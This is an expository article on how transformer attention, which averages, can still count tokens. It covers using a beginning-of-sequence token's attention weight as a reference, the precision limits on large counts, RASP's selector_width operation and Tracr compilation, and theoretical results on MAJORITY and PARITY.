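# How transformers count tokens and estimate frequencies with uniform attention

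## How attention averages, and how an average becomes a count

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of small units, and its central operation, attention, combines information from different places in that sequence. Many tasks on sequences involve counting, such as tracking how often a word has occurred, how many brackets are still open, or how long a line has become. But attention computes averages, and you can't tell from an average alone how many items went into it. For example, a class of three pupils and a class of three hundred can have the same average grade.

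Transformers can still count, for example by using a fixed symbol at the start of the input. When attention is spread evenly over that symbol and every item being counted, the symbol's share of attention falls as the number of items grows. Later parts of the network can then convert that share into a count.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each position in the sequence then has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A layer consists of attention followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. The MLP can compute complicated functions of the vector at one position but has no access to the others.

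Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at position i gives a score sᵢ, also called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight on position i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all visible positions j)

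The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so when the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, it outputs a weighted average. In the language models discussed here, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Apart from the mask, none of this depends on word order, so most models add a positional encoding. A common one is rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that distance affects their dot product. A NoPE model has no positional encoding. Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, written here as §, before the text. It is the same symbol for every input and occurs exactly once.

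### Why an average gives only a proportion

Uniform attention gives equal weight to every position in some set. In the simplest case, the set is every visible position. If all L tokens have the same score, the exponentials cancel and each token gets weight 1/L. If the value is 1 for every token "a" and 0 for every other token, and c of the L tokens are "a", the head outputs c/L. The output is 3/4 for both "a b a a", which has three a's, and "a b a a a b a a", which has six. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) builds the same behaviour into RASP, a small programming language that mirrors a transformer's operations. RASP's command for combining values from different positions averages them.

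Adding layers does not help, at least when every position attends to the whole sequence. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue this in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* by comparing a sequence with the same sequence written twice. Without positional information, each token in the doubled sequence produces the same exponential as before, but the softmax denominator is twice as large, so each attention weight halves. Each value also occurs twice, so the average is unchanged. Both copies of a token therefore leave the layer with the same vector as the single token did. The MLP maps equal vectors to equal vectors, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The final output is therefore the same for both sequences, even though the correct count has doubled.

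Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved an earlier and stronger form of this result in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. A transformer without positional encodings gives the same output for any two strings that contain each symbol in the same proportion, whatever their order or length. Such a transformer cannot decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, because it gives the same output for "ab", which has one, and "aabb", which has two. It can, however, decide whether a string has more a's than b's, because the answer depends only on their proportions.

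With a causal mask, the last position still attends to the whole sequence, so the argument holds for a single layer, but it can fail in a deeper model. In "a b a b", the third position averages over two a's and one b. No position in "a b" has that mixture, so a second layer can detect the difference.

The mask makes no difference on a run of a single repeated token, because every prefix of "a a a a" has the same average, whatever the weights. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained transformers with one, two and four layers to output the running count on runs of 50 identical tokens. Without a BOS token, both NoPE and RoPE models scored 2%, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer at all 50 positions. RoPE changes the attention weights by changing queries and keys, but any weighted average of identical values is that same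 value. With a BOS token, both kinds of model scored 100% at every depth.

The models still scored 0% on runs of 51 to 100 tokens, even though the training data included the number words up to 100 in order. The BOS token supplied the missing information, but the models did not learn to use it in a way that extends to larger counts.

Chang and Bisk's results on mixed sequences fit the point about depth. At each token, the model had to count how many tokens of that kind had appeared so far, with ten kinds and no BOS token. Taking the best of five runs in each case, one-layer NoPE models reached 96% accuracy on the training length and 9.3% on longer sequences, while two-layer models reached 99.7% and 94.1%.

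### Turning the BOS weight into a count

To recover the number of items in an average, it is enough to include one item that is recognisable and occurs exactly once. Suppose a head gives the same score s to the BOS token and to n matching tokens, and all other tokens score so low that their weight is negligible. Softmax then gives the BOS token

e^s / ((n + 1) e^s) = 1/(n + 1).

If the BOS token's value is 1 in some coordinate and every other token's value is 0 there, the head writes w, its attention weight on BOS, into the residual stream. An MLP can then compute the count, n = 1/w − 1, although Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width it needs grows with input length.

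In the sequence "§ a b a a", where § is the BOS token, let the query be at the final "a". The § and the three a's share the top score and "b" gets no weight, so each of the four has weight 1/4. The inverse of 1/4 is 4, and subtracting one for § leaves 3, the number of a's. Because of the causal mask, the same head also produces a running count. The weight on § is 1/2 at the first "a", which gives a count of 1, and 1/3 at the second, which gives 2.

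A token other than BOS can also serve as the reference. In Yehudai and colleagues' construction, the model counts occurrences of the sequence's last token, which they mark with a positional tag. That token is one of the c matches, so its weight is 1/c, which the MLP inverts to get the count. This works only for counts of one or more. A reference outside the counted set, such as BOS, also works for a count of zero, where the BOS weight is 1.

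Training can find this solution, though not reliably. *Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to count the ones in each of four bracketed regions within 512-token sequences of zeros and ones. The best model had a causal mask, no positional encoding (NoPE) and a BOS token. Its final attention layer attended only to the ones in the relevant region and to the BOS token, and a formula built from those two contributions closely matched the model's output. Other NoPE runs often failed to converge to a good solution. RoPE runs succeeded more often, and the best of them used the same circuit.

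One model without a BOS token used the closing brackets as its reference. The training data always had four of them, so this worked until Golkar and colleagues tested sequences with three regions. Another model used the zeros, whose number in random input is roughly half the sequence length. It worked with three regions but failed on sequences of 300 tokens. Both failures are predictable, because k reference tokens have a joint weight of k/(n + k). A network whose later weights are fitted to one value of k will get n wrong when k changes, which can happen with brackets and zeros but not with the BOS token.

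A head can put a large weight on the BOS token without counting. Pretrained language models routinely put heavy attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), the sink keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. In a model trained with a fixed BOS token, removing that token at test time cut the paper's measure of sink strength from about 91% to 0.05% and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A head with nothing to match would also put all its weight on the BOS token, which is the n = 0 case of the formula. To show that a head counts, one has to show that its BOS weight falls as 1/(n + 1) when matches are added, and that later layers use the result.

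### Phantom matches

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the tokens that do not match always take a little. Let the BOS token and c matching tokens score s, and let the other L − c tokens score 0, where L leaves out the BOS token itself. The BOS weight is then

e^s / ((c + 1) e^s + (L − c)) = 1 / (c + 1 + (L − c) e^(−s)).

Compared with the ideal case, the denominator has an extra term, (L − c)e^(−s). An MLP that applies 1/w − 1 will add this term to the count. In "§ a b a a" with s = 3, the single "b" contributes e^(−3), about 0.05, so the recovered count is 3.05, which rounds to the correct count, 3.

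The required score s grows with the logarithm of the input length. With 1,000 non-matching tokens and s = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, the non-matching tokens together add 1 to the count, so a true count of 3 comes out as 4. Rounding corrects this error only if it is below one half, so s must exceed ln 2000 ≈ 7.6. With a million non-matching tokens, s must exceed about 14.5. Yehudai and colleagues note the same logarithmic growth in their construction and expect it to cause problems for optimisation and precision.

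The phantom term is a systematic error, and a network that also has the length L can in principle remove it. Rearranging the formula gives

c = (1/w − 1 − L e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is exact for any s above zero. The correction depends on s being the same constant every time. If the scores of non-matching tokens vary with their content, as they generally will when embeddings overlap, the phantom term varies too and a fixed correction no longer cancels it.

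### The shrinking gap between counts

Even with perfect scores, large counts sit close together. The BOS weights for n and n + 1 matches differ by

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

| Matches n | BOS weight | Drop when one match is added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

With ten times as many matches, the gap between the BOS weights for consecutive counts is about a hundred times smaller. An error of 0.0001 in the BOS weight therefore shifts the count by only about 0.01 at n = 9, but by about 1 at n = 99.

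The precision needed to tell neighbouring counts apart depends on how the hardware stores numbers. With a fixed number of decimal places, the places needed grow as twice the logarithm of n. Floating-point formats instead keep a fixed number of significant digits. The gap between neighbouring weights, relative to the weight itself, is 1/(n + 2), so the digits needed grow only as the logarithm of n. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, enough to give every count up to about 180 its own stored weight. Beyond that, neighbouring counts begin to share a stored weight. Even when the stored weights differ, the MLP must respond steeply enough to separate them, and any other noise in the residual stream makes this harder.

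Correspondingly, the model that Golkar and colleagues analysed produced a probability distribution over possible counts that became wider as the true count grew.

### Position as the simplest count

If every token counts as a match, the number of matches equals the position. When the BOS token is at position 1 and a head attends uniformly to all visible tokens, the head averages over t tokens at position t, including BOS, so the BOS weight is 1/t.

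The idea that a causal model might find its position this way goes back at least to *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). Haviv and colleagues trained small predictors, called probes, on the internal vectors of 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE language models and found that the probes could recover a token's position. They conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one.

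Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a transformer can compute a token's position t this way by writing down the weights. Their construction uses three coordinates of the embedding. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 for the BOS token only, and the third starts at 0. The keys depend only on the first coordinate, so they are all equal and attention is uniform whatever the query. The values come from the second coordinate, so their average at position t is 1/t. The head writes this average into the third coordinate, and the MLP converts it to t. Kazemnejad and colleagues remark that a fixed instruction at the start of a prompt could serve the same purpose as the BOS token.

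Once t is available, later layers can compute distances. A query containing (1, −t) and a key containing (i, 1) have the dot product i − t, which falls as the key at position i gets further away.

Position also gives a second way to count other things. In *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), Yang and Chiang use uniform attention over all visible tokens to compute two numbers at each position: the proportion of those tokens that satisfy a condition, and the BOS weight 1/t. Dividing the proportion by 1/t gives the count. No head has to separate matches from non-matches by score, so there are no phantom matches, though the precision problem remains.

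The 2023 proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and Kazemnejad and colleagues already had doubts about whether it does. They compared the attention patterns of trained NoPE models with those of models that had explicit encodings. The NoPE patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's encoding, which adds a learned bias for each distance between tokens, and among the least similar to those of models with absolute position encodings. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) used training data in which the useful information sat at particular positions. Models with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favor only the start of the sequence, whereas a working position code should have let them learn to favor any position. This result does not contradict the proof, but it suggests that training in this setting did not find the proof's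 construction.

Zuo and colleagues proposed a different source of position in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025). Nearby positions average over almost the same tokens, so their vectors are similar, and the degree of similarity can indicate distance without a count. Explicit encodings still have a practical advantage. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compared otherwise similar models trained on 16 billion tokens, and the NoPE model predicted text worse than the RoPE model throughout training. The paper attributes this to a limit on how fast NoPE models can develop positional information.

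The 1/t effect appears in ordinary pretrained models, including those with RoPE, which is designed to convey only relative distance. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much better attention scores can be predicted when absolute position is added to relative distance. They then removed the causal mask, so that every softmax sum had the same number of terms, and measured again. At the first five positions, the mask accounted for 80% of the effect in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in a Mistral model. These percentages assume that the effects of the mask and the other source they identified, the residual stream, add together, which is only approximately true. Part of the residual stream's contribution came through the BOS token. Replacing that token's embedding in Llama removed 40% of the contribution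 at early positions.

Almost all of the effect lay within the first 25 tokens. It dropped about fourfold from the first five positions to the following seven, and halved again over the next thirteen. A signal that depends on the number of terms in a sum should weaken this way, because each added term matters less as the sum grows.

Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, found the same dilution in whole-prefix averages. The average at position 1,000 shares 99% of its terms with the average ten positions earlier, and the two are nearly indistinguishable. But when each average covers only a sliding window of 64 tokens, neighbouring positions share 63 terms and positions two apart share 62, however long the text is. Dawes and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters that alternate such windows with NoPE layers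 attending to the whole text. They found that the similarity between nearby positions grew stronger during training and carried over into the attention scores of the NoPE layers.

They also cite an earlier study by Puvvada and colleagues, in which probes could read absolute position from models made only of full-range NoPE layers but not from hybrids of this kind. Large models, including Kimi K3 in 2026, now use NoPE layers in hybrids. This evidence suggests that such models track the distance between two tokens, and there is no sign that they recover t from the BOS weight.

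## Counting selected positions in RASP and in compiled transformers

Weiss and colleagues designed the RASP programming language so that people could write an algorithm for a transformer as a short program and read off how many layers and heads it needs. In RASP, the BOS calculation is a single reusable operation called `selector_width`, which counts the positions that a head attends to. Its definition is the 1/(n + 1) formula written as code.

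### How RASP programs correspond to transformers

A RASP program works with sequences that have one value for each input position. The functions that produce these sequences are called s-ops (sequence operators). The built-in s-ops are `tokens`, which returns the input itself, and `indices`, which returns the positions, numbered from 0. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every index, work on values at the same position and correspond to the MLP.

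RASP moves information between positions in two steps. First, `select` compares a key at every position with a query at every position and returns a selector, which records the pairs that satisfy a condition. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks, for each position, all positions that hold the same token. Then `aggregate` takes a selector and an s-op and averages the s-op's values over the selected positions. Together, these steps correspond to an attention head that gives all selected positions the same high score and all others strongly negative scores. Every head in a RASP program therefore attends uniformly to the positions marked by its selector.

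The RASP compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs by tracing which results depend on which. Each `aggregate` becomes a head in a layer after everything it depends on, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest possible MLP. The compiler produces this plan but no weights. It also ignores the size of the MLPs, because RASP allows any elementwise function. For example, computing 1/x takes one line of RASP, however wide an MLP it would need.

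RASP describes transformers without a causal mask, so every position can see the whole input.

### The selector_width program

`selector_width` takes a selector and returns, for each position, how many positions it selects. The table traces the program for the input "§hello", with § at position 0, and a selector that matches equal tokens. It shows the values at position 3, the first "l".

| Variable in the program | How the program computes it | Result at the first "l" |
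|---|---|---|
| `light0` | 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| `or0` | The selector, with position 0 added | Positions 0, 3 and 4 |
| `or0_0_frac` | The average of `light0` over `or0` | 1/3 |
| `or0_width` | The inverse of that average | 3 |
| `bos_res` | The inverse minus one | 2 |

The program adds position 0 to the selection whether or not the selector chose it, then does the BOS calculation. The same steps give 1 at "h", "e" and "o", so the counts for the whole word are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

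Without §, position 0 holds an ordinary token, which may itself be a match. For the final "l" in both "lol" and "gel", `or0` contains position 0 and the final position, so the average is 1/2 and the calculation gives 1. That is correct for "gel", but "lol" has two l's. The program therefore needs a second head, whose selector, `and0`, keeps position 0 only if the original selector included it. This head returns 1 for "lol" and 0 for "gel". Adding its output to the first result gives the correct counts, 2 and 1.

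In "gel", the second head selects no positions, so RASP returns a default value of 0. A softmax head must always attend to something, because its weights sum to one. Compiling RASP programs into actual weights therefore requires a workaround.

RASP computes the length of the input the same way, using a selector that marks every position. In "§hello", the average of `light0` is therefore 1/6, and its inverse is 6, the length including §.

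### Histograms and sorting

The histogram task is to count, for each token, how often that token occurs in the input. The RASP solution applies `selector_width` to the selector for equal tokens. It needs one layer, with one head if the input has a BOS token and two otherwise.

The double histogram counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does, including itself. In "§aaabbccdef", the answer is 1 for "a", the only letter that occurs three times. It is 2 for "b" and "c", which occur twice, and 3 for "d", "e" and "f", which occur once. In the first layer, one head computes the ordinary histogram and another finds the first occurrence of each letter by checking for earlier copies. In the second layer, a single head at each position selects the first occurrences of letters with the same histogram value as its own. A "b" therefore selects one "b" and one "c", and the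 count is 2. If it selected every position with the same histogram value, it would include both b's and both c's and get 4.

Sorting also reduces to counting, because a token's place in the sorted order is the number of tokens smaller than it. Each position selects all smaller tokens, plus any equal tokens that come earlier, which settles ties. If the input starts with a BOS token, written §, the program adds one to the count so that § keeps position 0. In "§cba", two letters are smaller than "c", so "c" belongs at position 3, and no letter is smaller than "a", so "a" belongs at position 1. A second head then copies each token to its place. Its selector picks exactly one position, so the average is the value at that position.

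Combined, the two programs sort an input's distinct tokens by frequency in three layers. Weiss and colleagues also wrote RASP programs that recognise balanced brackets.

### What transformers learned without seeing the programs

A RASP program gives an upper bound on the layers and heads a task needs, provided that the MLPs can compute the program's element-wise operations. To test these bounds, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes using only inputs and correct outputs. The sequences had 0 to 100 tokens, drawn at random from 26 letters for the counting tasks and from 100 symbols for sorting. The embeddings had 256 dimensions, and each task had four training runs with different learning-rate settings.

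On the histogram task with BOS, the best model with one layer and one head reached 100% accuracy. Its attention also matched the program, with each position attending to § and to the copies of its own token. This was the only one of eight tasks with a recorded full match.

They then trained smaller models on the other tasks. The table gives average accuracy for the tasks that involve counting, except the bracket tasks. The models in the last column had one fewer layer but twice as many heads and twice the embedding size.

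| Task | Predicted layers and heads per layer | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, doubled width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram without BOS | 1 and 2 | 99.9% | 91.9% | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2 and 2 | 99.0% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| Sorting | 2 and 1 | 99.8% | – | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Sorting by frequency | 3 and 2 | 93.9% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

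The drop to 91.9% on the histogram without BOS fits the argument for a second head. A single head could get most answers right by using the BOS calculation as if the first token never matched. It would be wrong only at the first token and its later copies. In data like this, those make up about 6% of all tokens, or about 9% if every sequence has equal weight. The shortcut would score between 91% and 94%, close to the measured figure, but average accuracy doesn't show which positions the models got wrong.

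On the double histogram, removing a layer cut accuracy from 99.0% to 40.5%. Doubling the smaller model's width raised accuracy to 83.5%, so part of the loss came from the model's overall size rather than its depth.

Models with one layer sorted almost as well as models with two. The one-layer models spread their attention fairly evenly over the input, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that these models had learned a different method, a form of bucket sort. One head averages all the tokens, so every position receives the frequency of each of the 100 symbols. The model can then compute which symbol belongs at each position. Dividing by the frequency of § in the same average would turn these frequencies into counts. This method depends on a small, fixed set of symbols, whereas the RASP program can sort any set of keys.

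Training also produced a solution different from the program's for reversing a sequence, a task that requires the length of the input. The best model reached 99.99% accuracy, and its second layer moved the tokens as the program does. But its first head favoured the last position instead of attending uniformly, so the model seems to have computed the length in some other way.

In a separate experiment, Weiss and colleagues supervised the attention patterns as well as the outputs, adding a penalty for any difference between the model's attention and the program's. They trained one model per task for 250 epochs instead of 100. The models reached 99.9% accuracy on the double histogram, 99.0% on sorting and 99.9% on sorting by frequency, with attention patterns similar to the programs'. These runs confirm that transformer weights can implement the programs, but they are not evidence that training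 would find the programs without being given the patterns. For the same three tasks, the runs trained on outputs alone produced no full match.

Earlier research had found that many heads in the language model BERT attend to separator tokens, and had speculated that such a head is doing nothing. Weiss and colleagues suggest that separators may also help models count by serving as a fixed reference, as BOS does. They base this suggestion on their programs, not on measurements of BERT.

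### How Tracr turns a count into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, that translates a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer without any training. The original RASP compiler leaves out this step. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. A numerical variable has a single dimension, which holds its value. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value and is represented as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest.

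To build a head, Tracr starts with a score of 1 for every pair of positions in the selector and 0 for every other pair. It then adds a bonus to the score of the BOS token and multiplies all scores by 100. The size of the bonus depends on what the head is for:

- With a bonus of 1, BOS ends up with a score of 100, the same as every match, so it always gets an equal share of the attention.
- With a bonus of 1/2, BOS has a score of 50, below any match but above any non-match. It gets practically all the attention if nothing matches and practically none otherwise. This is how Tracr imitates a selector that selects nothing, and why it requires a BOS token in every input.

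To count selected positions, the head divides its attention equally among them and the BOS token. With the BOS token as the value input, it outputs x = 1/(1 + w), where w is the selector width, or the number of selected positions. The next MLP then recovers w. No second head is needed because BOS is always present. Non-matching tokens have a negligible effect, since each adds only e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44), to the recovered count.

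For numerical inputs, Tracr's MLPs split the possible range into intervals and assign an output value to each, so the MLP does not carry out a division. Tracr can choose suitable intervals because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed in advance, though a greater maximum length requires more intervals. With at most five tokens after BOS, for instance, x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, and the MLP has to map these to the counts 0 to 5.

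In the compiled sorting program, the first head and MLP count how many tokens are smaller than each token, and the second head uses that count to move each token to its sorted position. Tracr's heads accept only categorical keys and queries, so the model has to store the target position as a one-hot vector.

Tracr does not support the original program's way of breaking ties, which joins two selectors with "or". Adding the two selectors' scores would give 2 to a position chosen by both and 1 to a position chosen by only one. After multiplication by 100, softmax would put nearly all the weight on positions chosen by both, so the attention would no longer be uniform. Tracr's version of the program instead adds a small multiple of the position to each key, so that no two keys are equal. With changes like this, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper.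 They also note that the RASP program for length fails under a causal mask, because every position must be able to attend to the whole input.

They also tried compressing the sorting model's residual stream by freezing all of the model's weights and training only a projection between the original stream and a smaller one. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, where 1 means the same direction. Most of the difference came from the target position, which is the result of the count. The original model stored it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a number in a single dimension, even though only the projection was trained.

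### Compiled models as test cases

Researchers mostly use compiled models to test interpretability methods, which try to explain how a network computes its answers. They can check the explanation against the program the model was compiled from, which they can't do with an ordinary network. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), for example, tested a method for finding the relevant parts of a network on four compiled models. Two of them were compiled from the programs for sorting and for sorting by frequency, with sequences of at most six tokens. *TracrBench* (2024) offers a larger collection of test programs written by language models, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as 121 programs generated by GPT-4.

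Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover RASP programs from compiled weights, using pairs of weights and programs as training data. The network reproduced the exact program for more than 30% of the test models, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original.

An interpretability method that works on compiled models may not work on trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and that each feature has its own dimensions, while features in trained networks overlap. It instead trains models that implement a known algorithm but have realistic weights. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as only a minimum requirement for a method. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) uses compiled models to teach algorithms to existing language models, by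 training them to imitate the compiled models' internal representations.

### Restricting what programs may do with a count

RASP includes many programs that a transformer can represent but is unlikely to learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) defined RASP-L, a restricted version meant to contain only learnable programs. They conjecture that a transformer tends to handle inputs longer than those in its training data if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

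RASP-L keeps `selector_width` but limits what a program can do with the result. A selector width can be arbitrarily large, whereas other values must be 8-bit integers. The only operations allowed on widths are comparing those from the same call to `selector_width` and increasing or decreasing a width by one. A program cannot add two widths, halve one or convert one into an ordinary number.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for these limits. First, RASP-L forbids general arithmetic on positions, because position encodings learned on short inputs may not support it on longer ones. Unrestricted arithmetic on selector widths would allow it again, because under RASP-L's causal mask the width of a selector that marks every visible position gives the current position. Second, the weights needed to compute a selector width grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

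A RASP-L program can find the largest of several counts but cannot tell whether a count is even. To find the most frequent token, it counts the copies of each token seen so far, looks for the position with the highest count, and outputs the token there. Transformers trained on this task generalised well to longer sequences. Even those trained on sequences of at most 10 tokens had a median accuracy of 50% on sequences of 60 tokens with five different symbols. When transformers were trained to decide whether the number of ones is even, their accuracy was no better than chance on sequences five or more tokens longer than those in training.

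The ban on comparing separate counts looks too strict. Zhou and colleagues' own program for finding the more common symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones counts each symbol with a separate call and compares the results, which breaks this rule. They present their restrictions as a reasonable proposal that may not be the best one. C-RASP, another restricted version of RASP, allows such comparisons.

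Their conjecture concerns which tasks a transformer will learn, not whether the learned weights resemble the program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for such programs inside small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They rewrote each model as an equivalent program in a RASP-like language, then removed every part that made little difference to the output. They counted this as a success if the shortened program agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some model generalised to longer inputs, and failed on the three for which none did. It also succeeded on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) that had a generalising model.

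One task was again to find the most frequent token. The literal translation of a four-layer model had 16,201,616 lines, and the shortened program had three. The short version averages the tokens into a list of frequencies and gives the highest output score to the token with the highest frequency. It doesn't compute counts because frequencies are enough for this comparison.

Huang and colleagues found that a model trained on brackets nested at most four deep did use the BOS token as a unit of measurement. The extracted program allows another opening bracket only if the frequency of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the frequency of BOS. All three frequencies are counts divided by the same length, so the length cancels out and the model does not need to convert the BOS token's weight into a count.

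## Majority and other tests on the counts of earlier tokens

A model can answer some questions about counts from proportions alone. The simplest is MAJORITY, which asks whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1. One head with uniform attention can solve it. PARITY, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, depends on the same count, but transformers rarely learn it.

### Majority as a threshold on an average

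Suppose a head's query and key matrices are all zeros, so that its attention is uniform. If its values are the bits, the head outputs c/L, where c is the number of ones and L is the length of the string. A linear classifier subtracts 1/2 and accepts the string if the result is positive. For "1 0 1 1 0" the head outputs 3/5, so the classifier accepts.

The conditions c > L/2 and c/L > 1/2 are equivalent, so the model doesn't have to invert 1/x. It doesn't need a BOS token either, but including one doesn't change the result. If ones have value +1, zeros −1 and BOS 0, the average is the surplus of ones over zeros divided by L + 1, which is positive exactly when ones are the majority.

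A test with a fixed number, such as whether there are at least three more ones than zeros, does need the BOS weight as a unit, as in the program extracted from the bracket model.

The method's weakness is that its margin can be very small. If a string of odd length L has one more 1 than it has zeros, the average exceeds 1/2 by only 1/(2L), or about 0.0005 for 1,001 bits. A classifier that turns this margin into a probability with the usual sigmoid function gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5001, barely better than chance. Random strings usually lie further from a tie, at a typical distance of 1/(2√L), or about 0.016 for 1,001 bits.

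### Amplifying a small margin

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) study this loss of confidence. They start from Michael Hahn's lemma that changing one symbol in an input of length L changes a transformer's output by at most an amount of order 1/L. This is because each position gets a share of attention of order 1/L, which the rest of the network can magnify only by a fixed factor. When a single symbol decides the answer, the model's loss therefore approaches 1 bit per string as the strings get longer, which is no better than guessing.

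Increasing the weights applied to the margin raises confidence near a tie, but keeping that confidence constant requires the weights to grow in proportion to L. A trained model's weights are fixed, so they can maintain a given confidence only up to some length, and confidence falls on longer strings.

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can amplify small margins. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak store the margin s in a vector (s, −s, 0, ..., 0) with d entries. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is |s|√(2/d), so the first entry becomes +√(d/2) or −√(d/2), depending only on the sign of s, and a margin of 0.0005 gives the same result as a margin of 0.4.

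Implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the amplification to a factor of 1/√ε. With the common choice ε = 0.00001, the limit is about 316, so very small margins still shrink as 1/L. Chiang and Cholak measured the same pattern in models with hand-set weights. With ε = 0, the loss did not depend on length. With a positive ε, it was lower than without layer normalisation but still rose as strings got longer.

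They found a related problem in deciding whether a string starts with 1, which requires attention to only one position. As with phantom matches, a fixed advantage in score no longer keeps enough attention on that position as strings grow, so transformers trained on short strings could fail on longer ones. Multiplying all attention scores by the logarithm of the length solved the problem.

### Hard and saturated attention

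Theoretical work on transformers often replaces softmax with a simpler rule, such as hard attention, where a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise PARITY. He fixes some of the input bits so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others. In a long enough string, some unfixed bit then has no effect on the output, although flipping it changes the correct answer.

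Hard-attention transformers cannot solve MAJORITY either. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Later work showed that such circuits can simulate any hard-attention transformer, and researchers already knew that neither MAJORITY nor PARITY is in AC⁰.

Saturated attention is closer to softmax. It divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score:

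weight on position j = 1/(number of tied positions) if j is one of them, and 0 otherwise.

Saturated attention is hard attention when one position has the top score and uniform attention when every position ties. The BOS calculation also assumes saturated attention, which softmax approaches as the weights grow. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, used the one-layer solution to MAJORITY to prove that saturated transformers can recognise languages outside AC⁰.

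They also proved an upper limit: if the numbers inside the network are floating-point numbers, every language that a saturated transformer recognises is in TC⁰, which extends AC⁰ with gates that test whether at least k of their inputs are 1. With exact fractions instead, and sufficiently powerful functions at each position, a transformer could pack its entire input into one number and recognise any language.

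Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, note that results relating softmax transformers to TC⁰ usually let the number of digits of precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. With a fixed number of digits throughout, even softmax transformers are limited to AC⁰, so they cannot compute MAJORITY on long enough strings.

### Why parity is harder

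PARITY is in TC⁰, and Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that recognises it. Their model puts a start token at position 0, which makes N = L + 1 tokens in all. It works as follows:

1. A head with uniform attention computes c/N and 1/N, where c is the number of ones.
2. The position encoding supplies i/N at position i. An MLP combines the three numbers to mark position c, whatever token stands there. It never has to compute c itself, because N cancels out.
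3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

In "1 0 1 1", for example, the first layer marks position 3, which is odd, so the model accepts. The construction was correct on all tested strings of up to 1,000 bits. However, its margin is less than 2/N² when N is even, which means less than 0.000002 for N = 1,000.

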